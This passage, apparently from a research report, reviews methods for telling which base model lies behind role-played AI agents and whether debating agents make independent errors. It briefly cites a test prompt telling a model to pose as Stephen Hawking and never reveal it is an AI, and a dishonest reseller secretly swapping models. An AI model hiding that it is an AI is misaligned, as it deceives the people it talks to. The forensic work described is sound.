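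None of this shows whether the underlying model was recognisable. The Gemma customers may have sounded alike because Gemma has a strong style, or because they all wrote in a bland register that any model would produce. Every model played every persona, so the conversations could be used to test how alike an Anxious Inquirer and a Frustrated Complainer sound when one model plays both and when different models play them. Konnelly and colleagues reported only comparisons within each model.

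### Individual agents in the wild

Agents that people set up for their own purposes can be very easy to tell apart. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compares Reddit with Moltbook, a site modelled on it where AI agents write the posts. Each agent's owner chooses its model and usually writes a prompt that gives it an identity, interests and a manner. The researchers collected posts and comments from five communities on each site over two weeks in early 2026. They trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF word weights to identify which of 50 authors had written a text. It was right 89.6% of the time for Moltbook agents and 45.8% for Reddit users, compared with 2% for random guessing.

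Some Moltbook agents post a great deal, and more text makes an author's style easier to learn. The researchers therefore repeated the test with equal amounts of text from each author.

| Texts per author | Moltbook agents | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| 25 | 82.3% | 37.3% |
| 50 | 87.3% | 44.9% |

Topic could also explain part of the result, since an agent that writes only about trading is easy to identify from its vocabulary. When Goyal and colleagues used just eight measurements, such as word length, sentence length and the rate of questions, accuracy fell but was still much higher for agents (48.6%) than for Reddit users (14.7%). This may be partly because agents write more consistently than people. An agent's post length varied 36% less than a Reddit user's, and its sentence length varied 30% less.

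Some agents were more distinctive than others. On a map of the eight measurements, most formed a tight cluster, while a minority with extreme habits lay far outside it. The cluster may consist of agents that mostly use a model's default style, but Goyal and colleagues could not check this because they had no information about models or prompts.

The classifier was probably separating many agents that shared a model, by using differences in their prompts, subjects and posting habits, so the 89.6% does not mean that the 50 agents had 50 different sources. If the agents ran on ten base models and the classifier could recognise only the model, but did so perfectly, it would have to guess among the agents on each model. With equal amounts of text from each agent, it would be right 10/50, or 20%, of the time. Recognising models alone would produce the 87.3% in the last row of the table only if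 the agents ran on about 44 different models, which is unlikely.

### Recognising the model across prompts

The high function-word cosines in *LLMpedia* are only weak evidence that a model's style persists across its roles. They all compare articles by the same model, so M, the variance due to the model, does not affect them.

The cosines between personas were 0.96 to 0.98 for GPT-5 mini and 0.97 to 0.98 for Llama 3.3. But an article by GPT and an article by Llama might well score about the same, so these high scores may not be evidence of a shared model. The project has released its articles, so anyone could compare one model's conservative articles with another's left-leaning ones, preferably using z-scores.

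White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) provide much better evidence in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*. They gave 40 system prompts to each of six models, including two sizes of GPT-OSS, and had another model hold about 240,000 ordinary conversations with the resulting agents on 70 topics. A classifier that combined TF-IDF weights with measurements such as punctuation rates identified the base model 98% of the time from a few turns, whatever the prompt. It distinguished the two sizes of GPT-OSS with 95% accuracy.

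The same collection shows that agents with different prompts wrote in distinguishable styles. A classifier using TF-IDF weights averaged 91.4% accuracy at deciding which of two prompts an agent had. Choosing from a longer list of prompts was harder, and the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen model did not get much above 63%. Results also depended on how different the prompts were. Classifiers could distinguish an agent given a prompt from one given a two-sentence summary of it almost 99% of the time, but accuracy was below 80% when the second prompt was a paraphrase of the first.

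In the same set of conversations, programs could identify both the model and, to a lesser extent, the instructions. This is the clearest evidence that agents can have distinct voices while the model behind them remains recognisable. It also explains how the Moltbook agents could be so easy to tell apart even if their models still left fingerprints.

The main weakness for this report's purposes is that the prompts were mild. They asked for a professional, warm, concise or Socratic assistant, among others, all variants of the trained Assistant with no biography, opinions or unusual grammar. A Poet who distrusts statistics is further from that default, and a persona with explicit style rules, like those of Konnelly and colleagues, is further still. The six models were also small or old by late-2026 standards, so the 98% may not apply to models that follow style instructions more closely.

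### When a match means the same prompt

White and colleagues also built a system that compares two conversations and decides whether they came from the same agent, which they define as the same base model with the same system prompt. They trained it on 15 prompts and tested it on five others. Its AUC was 0.768 with one pair of conversations and 0.943 with 50 conversations per agent.

Two agents that this system labels as different may still run on the same model. In the main test, every pair that counted as different had the same base model and differed only in the prompt. If the Prosecutor and the Poet ran on one model, the system would correctly label them as different agents, but an investigator would be wrong to conclude that their models differed. A positive answer is more informative, since two agents with the same prompt and the same model do share a source. But an operator who wants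 several characters will give them different prompts, and the system is designed to separate agents whose prompts differ.

The system seems to rely more on what an agent says than on its style, as White and colleagues suggest. It kept most of its accuracy when another model paraphrased every reply, with the AUC falling by about 0.10. Relying on content makes sense for recognising a prompt, because a prompt largely controls what an agent says. To recognise a model across personas, an analyst would want a system that relies more on style.

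The researchers also tested the system on the customer-service assistants of five airlines. They removed the airlines' names, replaced destinations and flight details, and left out the opening turn. The AUC for single pairs was still 0.867. Each assistant evidently has a recognisable style, but the airlines don't disclose their models, and some may well use the same one.

### The same answers in a different voice

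A model playing a role may leave traces other than its writing style. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) compare models by their answers to multiple-choice questions, which removes wording from the comparison.

1. Give the known model 3,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and show each question several times with the options in a different order.
2. Keep the questions on which it gives the same wrong answer almost every time, with high confidence.
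3. Among these, choose 40 on which an unrelated model rarely gives the same wrong answer.
4. Put the 40 questions to the suspect model, again in several orders, and calculate how often its answers match.

The reasoning is that unrelated models often agree on correct answers but seldom share a particular set of mistakes. To test whether related models still match when they are used differently, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models under 11 altered conditions. Two of these were role-play prompts. In one, they told the model only that it was a teacher. In the other, they told it to be Stephen Hawking, to imitate his way of speaking and never to reveal that it was an AI. The other nine conditions included different sampling settings and added retrieved documents. Across all conditions, the AUC was 0.995, and the method found 93.5% of related pairs while wrongly matching no more than 1% of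 unrelated ones.

Those figures combine the role-play prompts with milder changes, but they still put a limit on how much role-play can have hurt detection. Of the 168 related pairs, 28 involved a role-play prompt. The method detected 93.5% of the related pairs, so it missed 11. Even if all 11 were role-play pairs, it found 17 of the 28. The true figure is probably higher, since the milder changes must have caused some of the misses.

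Zhang and colleagues ran older methods on the same pairs, including LLMmap, which turns a model's free-text replies to eight fixed questions into an embedding. When the known model was instruction-tuned, LLMmap had an AUC of 0.901 but found only 45% of related pairs at the 1% false-alarm rate. So the text of the replies still pointed to the source in most comparisons, though less reliably than the answers did.

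The method counts a model and its fine-tuned descendants as related, so a match does not show that two agents share the same weights. Choosing the questions requires the known model's token probabilities, and someone must then put those questions to the suspect agent. An outside investigator may not have this access. A platform that hosts the sugar panel could test the Prosecutor and the Poet this way if it could get token probabilities for a candidate model, but a reader with only the transcript could not.

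### Personas that a classifier has not met

An investigator will rarely have examples of the exact personas in a case, so the most relevant experiment would train a style classifier on some personas and test whether it can recognise the model under others. None of the experiments above did this. White and colleagues' base-model test used ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which doesn't reserve any prompts for testing. Their matching system was tested on new prompts, but its task was to tell prompts apart. *Stemma*'s questions were chosen without any role-play, so the teacher and Hawking prompts were new to it, but it doesn't measure style.

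The distinction matters because of C, the part of an agent's style that comes from how one model plays one persona. A classifier that has seen the Cheerful assistant played by all six models can learn that one of them expresses cheerfulness with exclamation marks and another with compliments. This helps it classify new conversations by the Cheerful assistant, but not by the Poet. The *LLMpedia* headings and the contrast between Gemini and Claude suggest that C can be large, so accuracy on familiar personas may overstate accuracy on new ones.

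A fair amount of the 98% may well carry over to new prompts. The classifier was a ridge regression, which gives each feature one weight per model and uses those weights for all 40 prompts. It can't easily apply one rule to the Cheerful assistant and another to the Formal one, so it must have found features that distinguish a model under most of the prompts. Those features are likely to help with a new prompt of the same type, but it is much less certain that they would help with a character who writes in dialect or verse.

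Existing collections would allow a direct test. A researcher could train on White and colleagues' conversations from 30 prompts and try to identify the models behind those from the other ten, keeping each prompt and its paraphrases on the same side of the split. Konnelly and colleagues' customer conversations would make a harder test, since the personas are more extreme and the messages shorter.

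### Long conversations

A persona prompt usually comes once, at the start, and its influence may fade as the conversation grows. Konnelly and colleagues warn that a model tends to drift back towards its default assistant voice. If so, P and C shrink while M stays the same, and the Prosecutor and the Poet would sound increasingly alike. Their later speeches would then be the best place to look for a shared model.

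White and colleagues found a pattern that fits this. They split 24-turn conversations into three-turn pieces and ran their matching system on each. The AUC was 0.87 for pieces from the first six turns and 0.77 for later ones, so agents with different prompts became harder to tell apart. But the system was trained on conversations that averaged fewer than five agent replies, and it may have done worse on later pieces simply because they were unlike its training data.

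Models can also drift away from the assistant voice. Konnelly and colleagues cite the Anthropic-published study of 275 roles as evidence of a return to that voice, but the study also found that long therapy-style or philosophical conversations moved models away from the Assistant. The direction probably depends on where the model starts and what the conversation is about. An agent playing a ghost may slip back into the assistant voice when asked about tax law, while a plain assistant may take on a new voice in an emotional conversation.

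Later speeches in a debate can also mislead because agents on different models may converge by repeating each other's words. An analyst can check for this by measuring how similar the agents' text is early in the debate and again late, both for pairs known to share a model and for pairs known not to. Fading personas should make the same-model pairs converge more than the others, whereas copying should affect both groups about equally.

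## False matches and missed matches

A false match links agents that run on different models, and a missed match is a failure to link agents that run on the same model. False matches usually happen because the agents share something other than a model, such as a prompt template, a subject, a conversation or a source of training data. Missed matches have more varied causes, including short texts and detailed personas. Most of these causes leave a pattern in the scores that an analyst can look for.

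### A shared template or subject

An operator who sets up several agents will often reuse one prompt template, and a platform may impose a house format on everyone. Either can put the same headings and stock phrases into text from different models. Models also have their own formatting and phrasing habits. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that all 200 Llama 3.3 responses examined had headings of the form "Step 1", about seven per response, and that a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses contained "Let's solve this step by step". But a customised prompt template can suppress these markers, and another could elicit numbered steps from any model, so the headings are poor evidence for or against a shared model.

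When a template causes the match, the agents' texts are very similar in layout and opening phrases, but their function words are no more similar than those of unrelated agents. The analyst can remove the formatting and stock phrases and score the texts again. A stronger check is to give the same template and task to several other models. If their replies resemble the agents' replies as closely as the agents' replies resemble each other, the template explains the match.

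A shared subject can cause false matches, mainly when the comparison uses character n-grams or general embeddings. In that case, two agents match when they answer the same question but not when they answer different ones. If the analyst can't obtain answers to different questions, masking the content helps. Zeng and Nini used POSNoise, a program that replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their grammatical class but keeps function words and punctuation. In "The tax hurts poor families", it keeps only the word "The". A match that remains after masking is unlikely to come from the subject's vocabulary, though it could still come from a shared genre.

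### Agents that pick up each other's phrasing

People adapt their language to whoever they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation. Language models do it too, and often more strongly. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured it in real conversations between people and two older ChatGPT models. For a given type of word, the score is

P(reply contains it | previous message contains it) − P(reply contains it).

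In English, ChatGPT averaged 0.442 for common nouns, meaning that when a user's message contained one of these nouns, ChatGPT was 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use it in the reply. Users averaged 0.141. For classes of function words, ChatGPT averaged 0.068, about twice the users' 0.035. Function words are therefore a safer basis for comparing debaters than vocabulary, but the other speaker's wording can still affect them. The scores showed no consistent trend over a conversation, so the effect can appear even in a short exchange.

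Models also adapt their language to each other. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) prompted two agents to start with different language and found that their sentence structures became more alike as they talked. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), most conversations between pairs of models ended with both repeating each other's sentences, although some ran the full 25 turns without this happening.

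An agent can lose its role as well as its phrasing. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 2,500 conversations between agents with assigned roles, mostly in commercial transactions. In the worst combination of model and subject, agents abandoned their role and mirrored their partner in 70% of conversations. This tended to happen after seven or more turns. A Poet that begins to argue like the Prosecutor may therefore be echoing it, whether or not the two run on the same model.

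The copying seems to depend on what an agent can currently read. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated forum in which each agent saw only the last three turns. On a measure where lower values mean greater similarity, adjacent turns scored 0.272 and turns three or more apart scored 0.287. The personas showed no lasting convergence. In a debate where every agent sees the whole transcript, however, each agent can still read everything the others have said.

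Human discussions are a poor baseline for judging how similar agents' styles are, because unrelated agents could look connected by that standard. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), agents discussing a claim often had more similar conversational styles than people did, even though what they said varied more. Style there meant the mix of moves a speaker makes, such as asking questions or agreeing.

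To check for copying, the analyst can compare replies that the agents wrote before reading each other's messages, or question each agent separately in a new conversation. If the match disappears, it probably came from copying during the debate.

### How one model's style spreads to another

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) measured how much a conversation's history can disguise a model. The experiment concerns companies that resell access to models. A dishonest reseller could answer a customer's first few messages with the model the customer is paying for, then switch to a cheaper one. The cheaper model would receive the earlier replies and might continue in their style.

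Tian started eight-turn conversations from 200 real user requests, and later added 60 new tasks. A small Llama model had written the later user messages in advance, so they did not depend on the replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol answered the first four turns, and a substitute model answered the last four. For comparison, each model also answered all eight turns alone.

Tian tested three classifiers that had been trained to distinguish 11 models, using conversations without a handoff for training and unseen conversations for the test. The first classifier was a logistic regression on TF-IDF weights for words and character n-grams, plus 43 measurements of style. The second used only the 43 measurements, and the third was a fine-tuned neural network. A reply was attributed to a substitute if it scored lower for the original model than 95% of that model's own replies at the same point.

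The table gives the percentage of substitute replies that the neural classifier caught. For the last column, its training data also included conversations with handoffs.

| Original model and substitute | Substitute alone | After handoff | After handoff, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87 | 54 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97 | 72 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, MiniMax M3 | 97 | 55 | 55 |
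| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 97 | 94 | 96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, MiniMax M3 | 68 | 45 | 57 |

The classifiers' training data did not include MiniMax M3, and retraining did not help them detect it after a handoff from Sonnet. The detection rate of the n-gram classifier, which is closer to traditional stylometry, fell more, from 87% to 45% for DeepSeek replacing Sonnet and from 51% to 24% for Haiku.

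Further tests showed that the substitutes were imitating style more than copying text. Across ten pairs of models, a handoff multiplied the neural classifier's odds in favour of the original model by about 680 on average. Measured on a logarithmic scale, this shift shrank by between two fifths and two thirds when a third model restated the earlier replies in its own words. When the restatement was in a third model's style, the substitute moved towards that model instead. Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences came from the earlier turns, and the shift was still present six turns after the handoff.

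A history influenced some models more easily than others. When Tian reversed the handoffs, so that the expensive model took over from an open one, Sonnet shifted less than any of the open models had, and Sol hardly shifted.

These figures may overstate the problem for the sugar panel. After a handoff, a model receives the earlier replies as if it had written them, whereas the Poet receives the Prosecutor's speeches as someone else's, a case Tian's experiment doesn't measure. The experiment does show that a style profile taken from fresh conversations can mislead. Two different models may look alike if they continue similar histories, and two copies of one model may look different if they continue histories written by different models.

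Tian's solution, called LINEUP, is to compare replies that share a history:

1. Take the conversation up to the reply in question.
2. Ask the suspected model to write that reply several times, with the same settings.
3. Score all the replies for how typical they are of the model, and note where the real one ranks.
4. Repeat for several turns and combine the ranks.

If the suspected model did write the reply, the reply is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Compared with four new replies, it will come last one time in five by chance, so a single turn is weak evidence. The chance of coming last four times in a row is 1 in 625. Over four turns, LINEUP caught 81% of conversations with substitutes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of those without.

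To adapt this to the panel, an analyst would give a candidate model the Poet's system prompt and the transcript so far, have it write new speeches, and check whether the Poet's real speech stands out from them. If the Poet's and the Prosecutor's speeches both blend in with one candidate's and stand out from the other candidates', that supports a shared model. The analyst should generate the comparison replies promptly, because companies change their services. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations.

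### Models trained on another model's output

The most persistent false matches come from distillation, because the student model permanently acquires some of its teacher's habits. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who's Behind the Text?* with ATLAS, a method that adapts a separate copy of a language model to each candidate family's writing and attributes a text to the family whose copy predicts it best. The candidates were GPT, Claude and Gemini, and the texts came from six student models with known teachers. ATLAS attributed 63% to 94% of the texts to the teacher's family, depending on the student. GPT's two students started from different models, one Qwen and one Llama, but ATLAS attributed most of the texts from each to GPT. If the Prosecutor ran on one of these students and the Poet on the other, a style test could easily mistake them for the same model.

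ATLAS also attributed 94% of texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo to Claude, and 91% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. No one has publicly established a teacher for either model, and Ko and colleagues don't assume there was one. The resemblance could also come from training on web pages that contain a lot of AI-written text. It is exaggerated because ATLAS had to choose among three families, none of them the models' own. Still, the adapted versions predicted almost all of these texts better than the unadapted model did, compared with only about 25% to 32% of texts by Falcon3 and Granite, two other models with no reported distillation.

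Stripping the formatting does not fully remove a teacher model's influence on its students. According to *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), students reproduced their teacher's characteristic sequences of grammatical tags even without the format markers from their training data.

A match may be false if both agents resemble some third model at least as closely as they resemble each other. The analyst should then train a classifier on the suspected relatives, because even similar models can sometimes be told apart. Modarres and colleagues could still distinguish student models from their teachers between 63% and 83% of the time after paraphrasing and stripping the replies. If the classifier can't separate texts known to come from the two models, as might happen with Claude and Kimi K3, the style test can at most narrow the source to the group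 of related models.

### Short texts and narrow tasks

Short texts cause missed matches partly because the same threshold doesn't suit every length. Sawant found that the average LUAR similarity between different human bloggers was 0.398 for single posts and 0.626 when five posts were pooled. A threshold set on pooled texts could therefore miss a match between short texts by the same author. The analyst needs a separate threshold for each length, and should check whether the result changes as more text comes in. If two agents move from "no match" to "match", the first result probably reflected a lack of text.

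A well-trained classifier can work on passages too short for a simple distance measure. Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on texts of roughly 90 to 220 words from five model families. It identified the correct family for 99.7% of them when the subject matter and model versions had appeared in its training data. But ATLAS was trained on about 30,000 texts per family, and an investigator comparing two unknown agents will rarely have nearly that many.

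Extra text helps less when the task is narrow, such as rewriting a passage or combining source notes, but even then the writing retains some of the model's style. When Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each prompt, the accuracy of embeddings rose from 30% to 49% on rewriting and from 26% to 53% on combining notes. To check whether a task is too narrow, the analyst can run it several times on known models. If pairs of answers from the same model score no higher than pairs from different models, a failure to match two agents on that task is uninformative, and the analyst needs freer writing from the agents.

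### Fine-tuned copies and rewritten text

Strictly speaking, two separately fine-tuned copies of a model no longer share a base model, because their weights differ. But an investigator tracing the agents' origins would still want to link them. Light fine-tuning may leave the link visible. When Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics problems, stronger updates made the copies easier to tell from the originals, but copies with similar update strengths remained hard to tell apart. Training on another model's output can change much more. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, student models with the same base model but different teachers showed different grammatical habits, each associated with the student's teacher.

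Distillation can therefore make two base models look like one, or make two copies of one base model look unrelated. If the investigator can question the agents, *Stemma*'s comparison of shared wrong answers is a better check than style, because it was designed to count a model's fine-tuned descendants as related.

Rewriting by another model also weakens the original fingerprint, as the accuracy figures for paraphrased replies showed, and it can create a false match. When Tian had an OLMo model edit replies by other models to imitate a given style, the classifier attributed 38% of the edited versions to OLMo. If one program polishes every agent's text, the agents may match because they share an editor. A sign of this is that all their texts resemble the editing model's. An analyst who suspects it can run texts from known models through the same program and use the edited texts as the reference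 population.

### Personas with detailed style rules

A persona whose prompt sets how often it hedges or asks questions can differ more from the model's default style than one with only a biography. This increases the risk of a missed match, but a change of persona doesn't always hide the model. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on text written under a default system prompt, then tested it on text written under a persona prompt and in unfamiliar subject areas. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 98.0%. The best older method scored 95.3%. This is good evidence that a fingerprint can remain detectable under a persona that wasn't in the classifier's training data, at least when the analyst knows the candidate families and has plenty of their text.

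New versions of the models were a much bigger problem. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on the oldest version of each model family and tested it on three newer ones, and accuracy fell to 84%. With new subjects and a persona prompt as well, it fell to 74%. An analyst who uses last year's samples of a model may fail to recognize text from its current version.

When a strong persona hides the model, later turns can make it easier to identify. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tracked three models playing sarcastic and cold characters for 100 turns. The sarcastic characters became less hostile and the cold ones warmer, and each moved towards the usual behaviour of its own model. The study measured tone, so it doesn't prove that function words drift back too. An analyst can test whether they do on known models, preferably in separate conversations so that the agents can't copy each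 other.

### Imitating real writers

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had models imitate more than 400 ordinary writers from a few samples each. The imitations were closer for news articles and emails than for blogs and forum posts, and adding more samples helped only a little.

In Zeng and Nini's experiment, GPT-4o rewrote emails, text messages and tweets in the style of other people. The four types of prompt ranged from a one-sentence instruction to a procedure in which the model proposed several plans and voted on them. Six verification methods were then used to test whether the person being imitated had written the result. Most of the log-likelihood ratios were negative, so the methods generally rejected the imitations, and no type of prompt consistently produced better ones. The results from one method, AdHominem, were often close to inconclusive. The imitations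 were also less repetitive than the writing of the people they imitated. People reuse favourite phrases, and the methods may partly rely on this.

Newer models had similar difficulty imitating individual writers in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, which tested six models on 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a different type of product. A review counted as a success if its LUAR distance from the person's own reviews was below the threshold that best separated human authors. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, and GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never. Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With each prompt, it copied about 700 sentences word for word from the samples, compared with 58 exact repeats between two sets of the reviewers' own texts.

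Each model kept a recognisable style while imitating all these people. On a map of the reviews, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster, except those of GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.2 Pro, which overlapped heavily. A classifier using word frequencies identified the source (a human or one of the six models) about 87% of the time. Its training data included no reviews by the people in the test set and no imitations of them, so it was recognising models in new roles. This is one of the most relevant results for role-played agents, although 100 product reviewers are a narrower range of roles than a Prosecutor and a Poet.

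Sawant's *PersonalBench* shows that a model can imitate its targets poorly and still write in a different voice for each one. Qwen's imitations had an average LUAR similarity of 0.48 to 0.51 to the bloggers' real posts, depending on the prompt, which is lower than the 0.626 between unrelated bloggers. But when Sawant compared the imitations with each other, LUAR similarity separated same-target pairs from different-target pairs with an AUC of 0.918. Some of that separation probably came from the bloggers' different subjects.

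The two results are compatible. Suppose one blogger uses "but" twice per 1,000 words and another uses it ten times, and a model imitating them uses it four and six times, respectively. Both imitations are wrong, but they differ from each other, and each can be consistent. A model imitating a real person has to match that person's style, while an operator who invents a Prosecutor and a Poet needs only two styles that are different and steady. Failure to imitate real people is therefore not evidence that a model can't sustain several voices.

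Zeng and Nini's result is weaker evidence of a detectable common source than it may seem, because the verification methods may be detecting general signs of machine writing. The study compared each GPT-4o imitation with the real person's writing, not with GPT-4o's imitations of other people. The evidence for a persistent fingerprint comes from the experiments that compared models with each other, such as the one using Amazon reviews.

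### Diagnosing an unexpected result

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents match in layout and stock phrases but not in function words | Shared template or house format | Strip both, then give the template to other models |
| Agents match only when they answer the same question | Shared subject | Use different questions or mask content words |
| Agents become more alike during a debate | Copying, or fading personas | Question each agent separately, and compare with known pairs |
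| Both agents resemble a third model as closely as each other | Distillation | Train a classifier on the suspected relatives |
| All the agents resemble the model that edited their text | Shared editor | Edit known texts in the same way |
| A match appears only as more text is added | Samples too short | Set a threshold for each length |
| Even known pairs from one model don't match on this task | Task too narrow | Collect freer writing |
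| Styles differ, but other evidence suggests a common origin | Separate fine-tuning | Compare wrong answers to factual questions |
| Agents differ early on but later approach one model's default style | Detailed personas | Run the same personas on known models |

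## Judging whether debating agents are independent

A style test may show that the Prosecutor, the Poet and the Economist run on one model, but how much weight their agreement deserves depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) describes the usual procedure for multi-agent debate. Several agents first answer a question alone. In each later round, they read one another's previous answers and may revise their own. A majority vote over the final answers decides the result.

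The vote can cancel mistakes that only a few agents make, and the discussion lets agents point out mistakes they spot. Neither helps when all the agents are wrong in the same way. Suppose five agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one agent.

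### Counting the effective voters

The direct way to measure dependence is the correlation between the agents' errors, ρ. It is 0 if one agent's mistakes say nothing about another's, and 1 if the agents always fail together. For two agents with the same error rate p, who are both wrong on a share q of the questions,

ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

If two agents each miss 300 of 1,000 questions and their errors are independent, they would both miss about 90 of the same questions. If they both miss 216 of the same questions, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is (0.216 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.6.

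A standard formula converts this correlation into an effective number of voters. If n agents make errors with variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent agents the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five agents with ρ = 0.6 therefore count as m = 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent agents. Adding more copies hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 1.7 here.

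The formula is exact for an average, such as the mean of five estimates of a sugar tax's revenue, but only approximate for a majority vote. In one case, the five agents share one answer on 60% of the questions and answer the rest independently. Their ρ is 0.6, and the majority is right 75.5% of the time, compared with 84% for independent agents.

Agents running on different models can also share errors. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models, in which models chose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict, and the more accurate models did so most. A clear difference in style therefore doesn't guarantee independence, and stronger models may not be more independent.

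Mixing models could still help. Suppose ρ is 0.6 for two agents on the same model and 0.2 for two on different models. If three of the five agents run on one model and two on another, the average ρ over the ten pairs is 0.36, and the five count as about 2.0 voters, instead of 1.5 if all five ran on the same model.

### Different voices, similar choices

Agents with a shared style are likely to share errors, since the same weights produce both. *Stemma*'s comparison of wrong answers also showed that some of a model's mistakes persist when it plays a role. But none of the debate experiments described here measured both the agents' writing style and the correlation between their errors, so they don't show how strong the link is.

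Two studies tested a closely related question, whether making the agents more distinct also makes their views or answers more varied. Fadel and colleagues had 25 agents with different occupations discuss political questions. In one version, each agent had to begin with an observation from its own working life and reason from it. A classifier could then identify an agent's occupation from its text 74% of the time, compared with 18% without the instruction and 16% by chance. But discussions in which occupations became easier to recognise did not clearly keep more diversity of opinion (rank correlation 0.15, not statistically significant).

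Ferreira and colleagues built teams of three agents for each of 23 open models, choosing from 50 unusual personas such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Some teams had nearly identical personas and others had very different ones, as measured by the model's internal representations of the persona descriptions. Teams with more varied personas did not disagree more in their first answers (the average rank correlation between variety and disagreement was −0.01). The study measured variety in the persona descriptions, not in the style of the answers, but its result is a reason not to assume that agents with different personas will have different opinions.

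In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how a persona affects individual choices. They stopped each of 40 stories and scripts 50% to 70% of the way through and had a language model play the main characters from that point. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each played all 40. A judge model then picked out 3,846 decision points, where a character made a choice with consequences, and rated how forceful each action was on five levels: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross a line (for example, by threats or deception).

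The researchers compared three ratings at each decision point:

1. The level that the persona called for. The judge read the persona and the situation without seeing what the character did, and could add one neighbouring level if the persona supported it.
2. The level of the action that the character took.
3. The level of the action that the same model chose without the persona. It kept the character's name, location, factual memories and the story so far, but lost the traits, values and goals.

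The main results cover the 2,824 decision points left after the researchers excluded characters whose answers in interviews during the story did not match their personas well enough. At about three quarters of these points, the model's choice without the persona was already within the range acceptable for the persona. The persona changed the level of force in a way that suited the character at 7% of points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 16% to 18% for the other five models.

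Style alone could not have revealed this, because a character can speak distinctively and describe its own personality accurately while choosing much as the model would without a persona. How well a character expressed its traits in interviews had little relation to how often its persona changed its choices (rank correlations between −0.22 and 0.09). On the sugar panel, the Prosecutor and the Poet might give very different speeches and still both recommend a small trial of the tax, because the model tends to recommend trials.

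When the persona and the model's default disagreed, the default was more often the milder one. Characters also tended to leave conflicts open. Only seven of the 240 replayed stories ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original authors resolved the central tension. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original, but when any of the six models plays her, she neither accepts nor refuses. If models from six developers share this caution, a debate among all six could be cautious too. But some of the resemblance may come from GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the story world in every replay.

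Fewer than one choice in five is a lower bound on the persona's effect, because the researchers removed the persona only at the moment of decision and the earlier events still reflected its influence. Their upper bound is the 80% to 86% of actions that fitted the persona, so the true effect could be much larger. The five-level scale also hides differences between actions of equal force. Personas called for "press" at 53% of points, so a model that usually pressed on would often have matched them. The study doesn't measure errors, since the choices in a story have no correct answer. It shows how a model's default can limit the differences between characters, which is a reason to test whether debaters with different personas decide differently.

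### Whether mixing models helps

If agents running on the same model share errors, a team of different models should do better. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they usually measure accuracy, which also depends on how good the individual models are.

*ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) compared several kinds of team on 200 questions from each of four tests. The tests were MATH Level 5 (competition problems), GSM8K (school arithmetic), and MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro (both academic knowledge). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

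| Method | MATH Level 5 | GSM8K | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 43.0 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 61.5 |
| Debate, one model | 53.5 | 64.5 | 66.5 | 54.0 |
| Debate, one model with different role or reasoning prompts | 59.0 | 95.5 | 66.5 | 53.5 |
| Debate, three models | 63.5 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 76.0 |
| Vote without debate, three models | 50.5 | 93.0 | 87.5 | 71.5 |

Different prompts greatly improved debate on GSM8K but made almost no difference on the two knowledge tests, where three different models did much better. Niu and Zhang infer that agents on one model share gaps in factual knowledge, which a role prompt can't fill.

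Shared ignorance may explain part of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it. One agent alone scored 82.0% on MMLU, and debating copies of the same model scored 66.5%. If the copies had only shared the single agent's gaps in knowledge, they should have done about as well as it did. The debate must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, or made the agents fail in another way. Model quality also confounds the comparison between one-model and mixed teams. The one-model teams all used GPT-4o mini, while the mixed team added DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus, and the study did not test those two alone.

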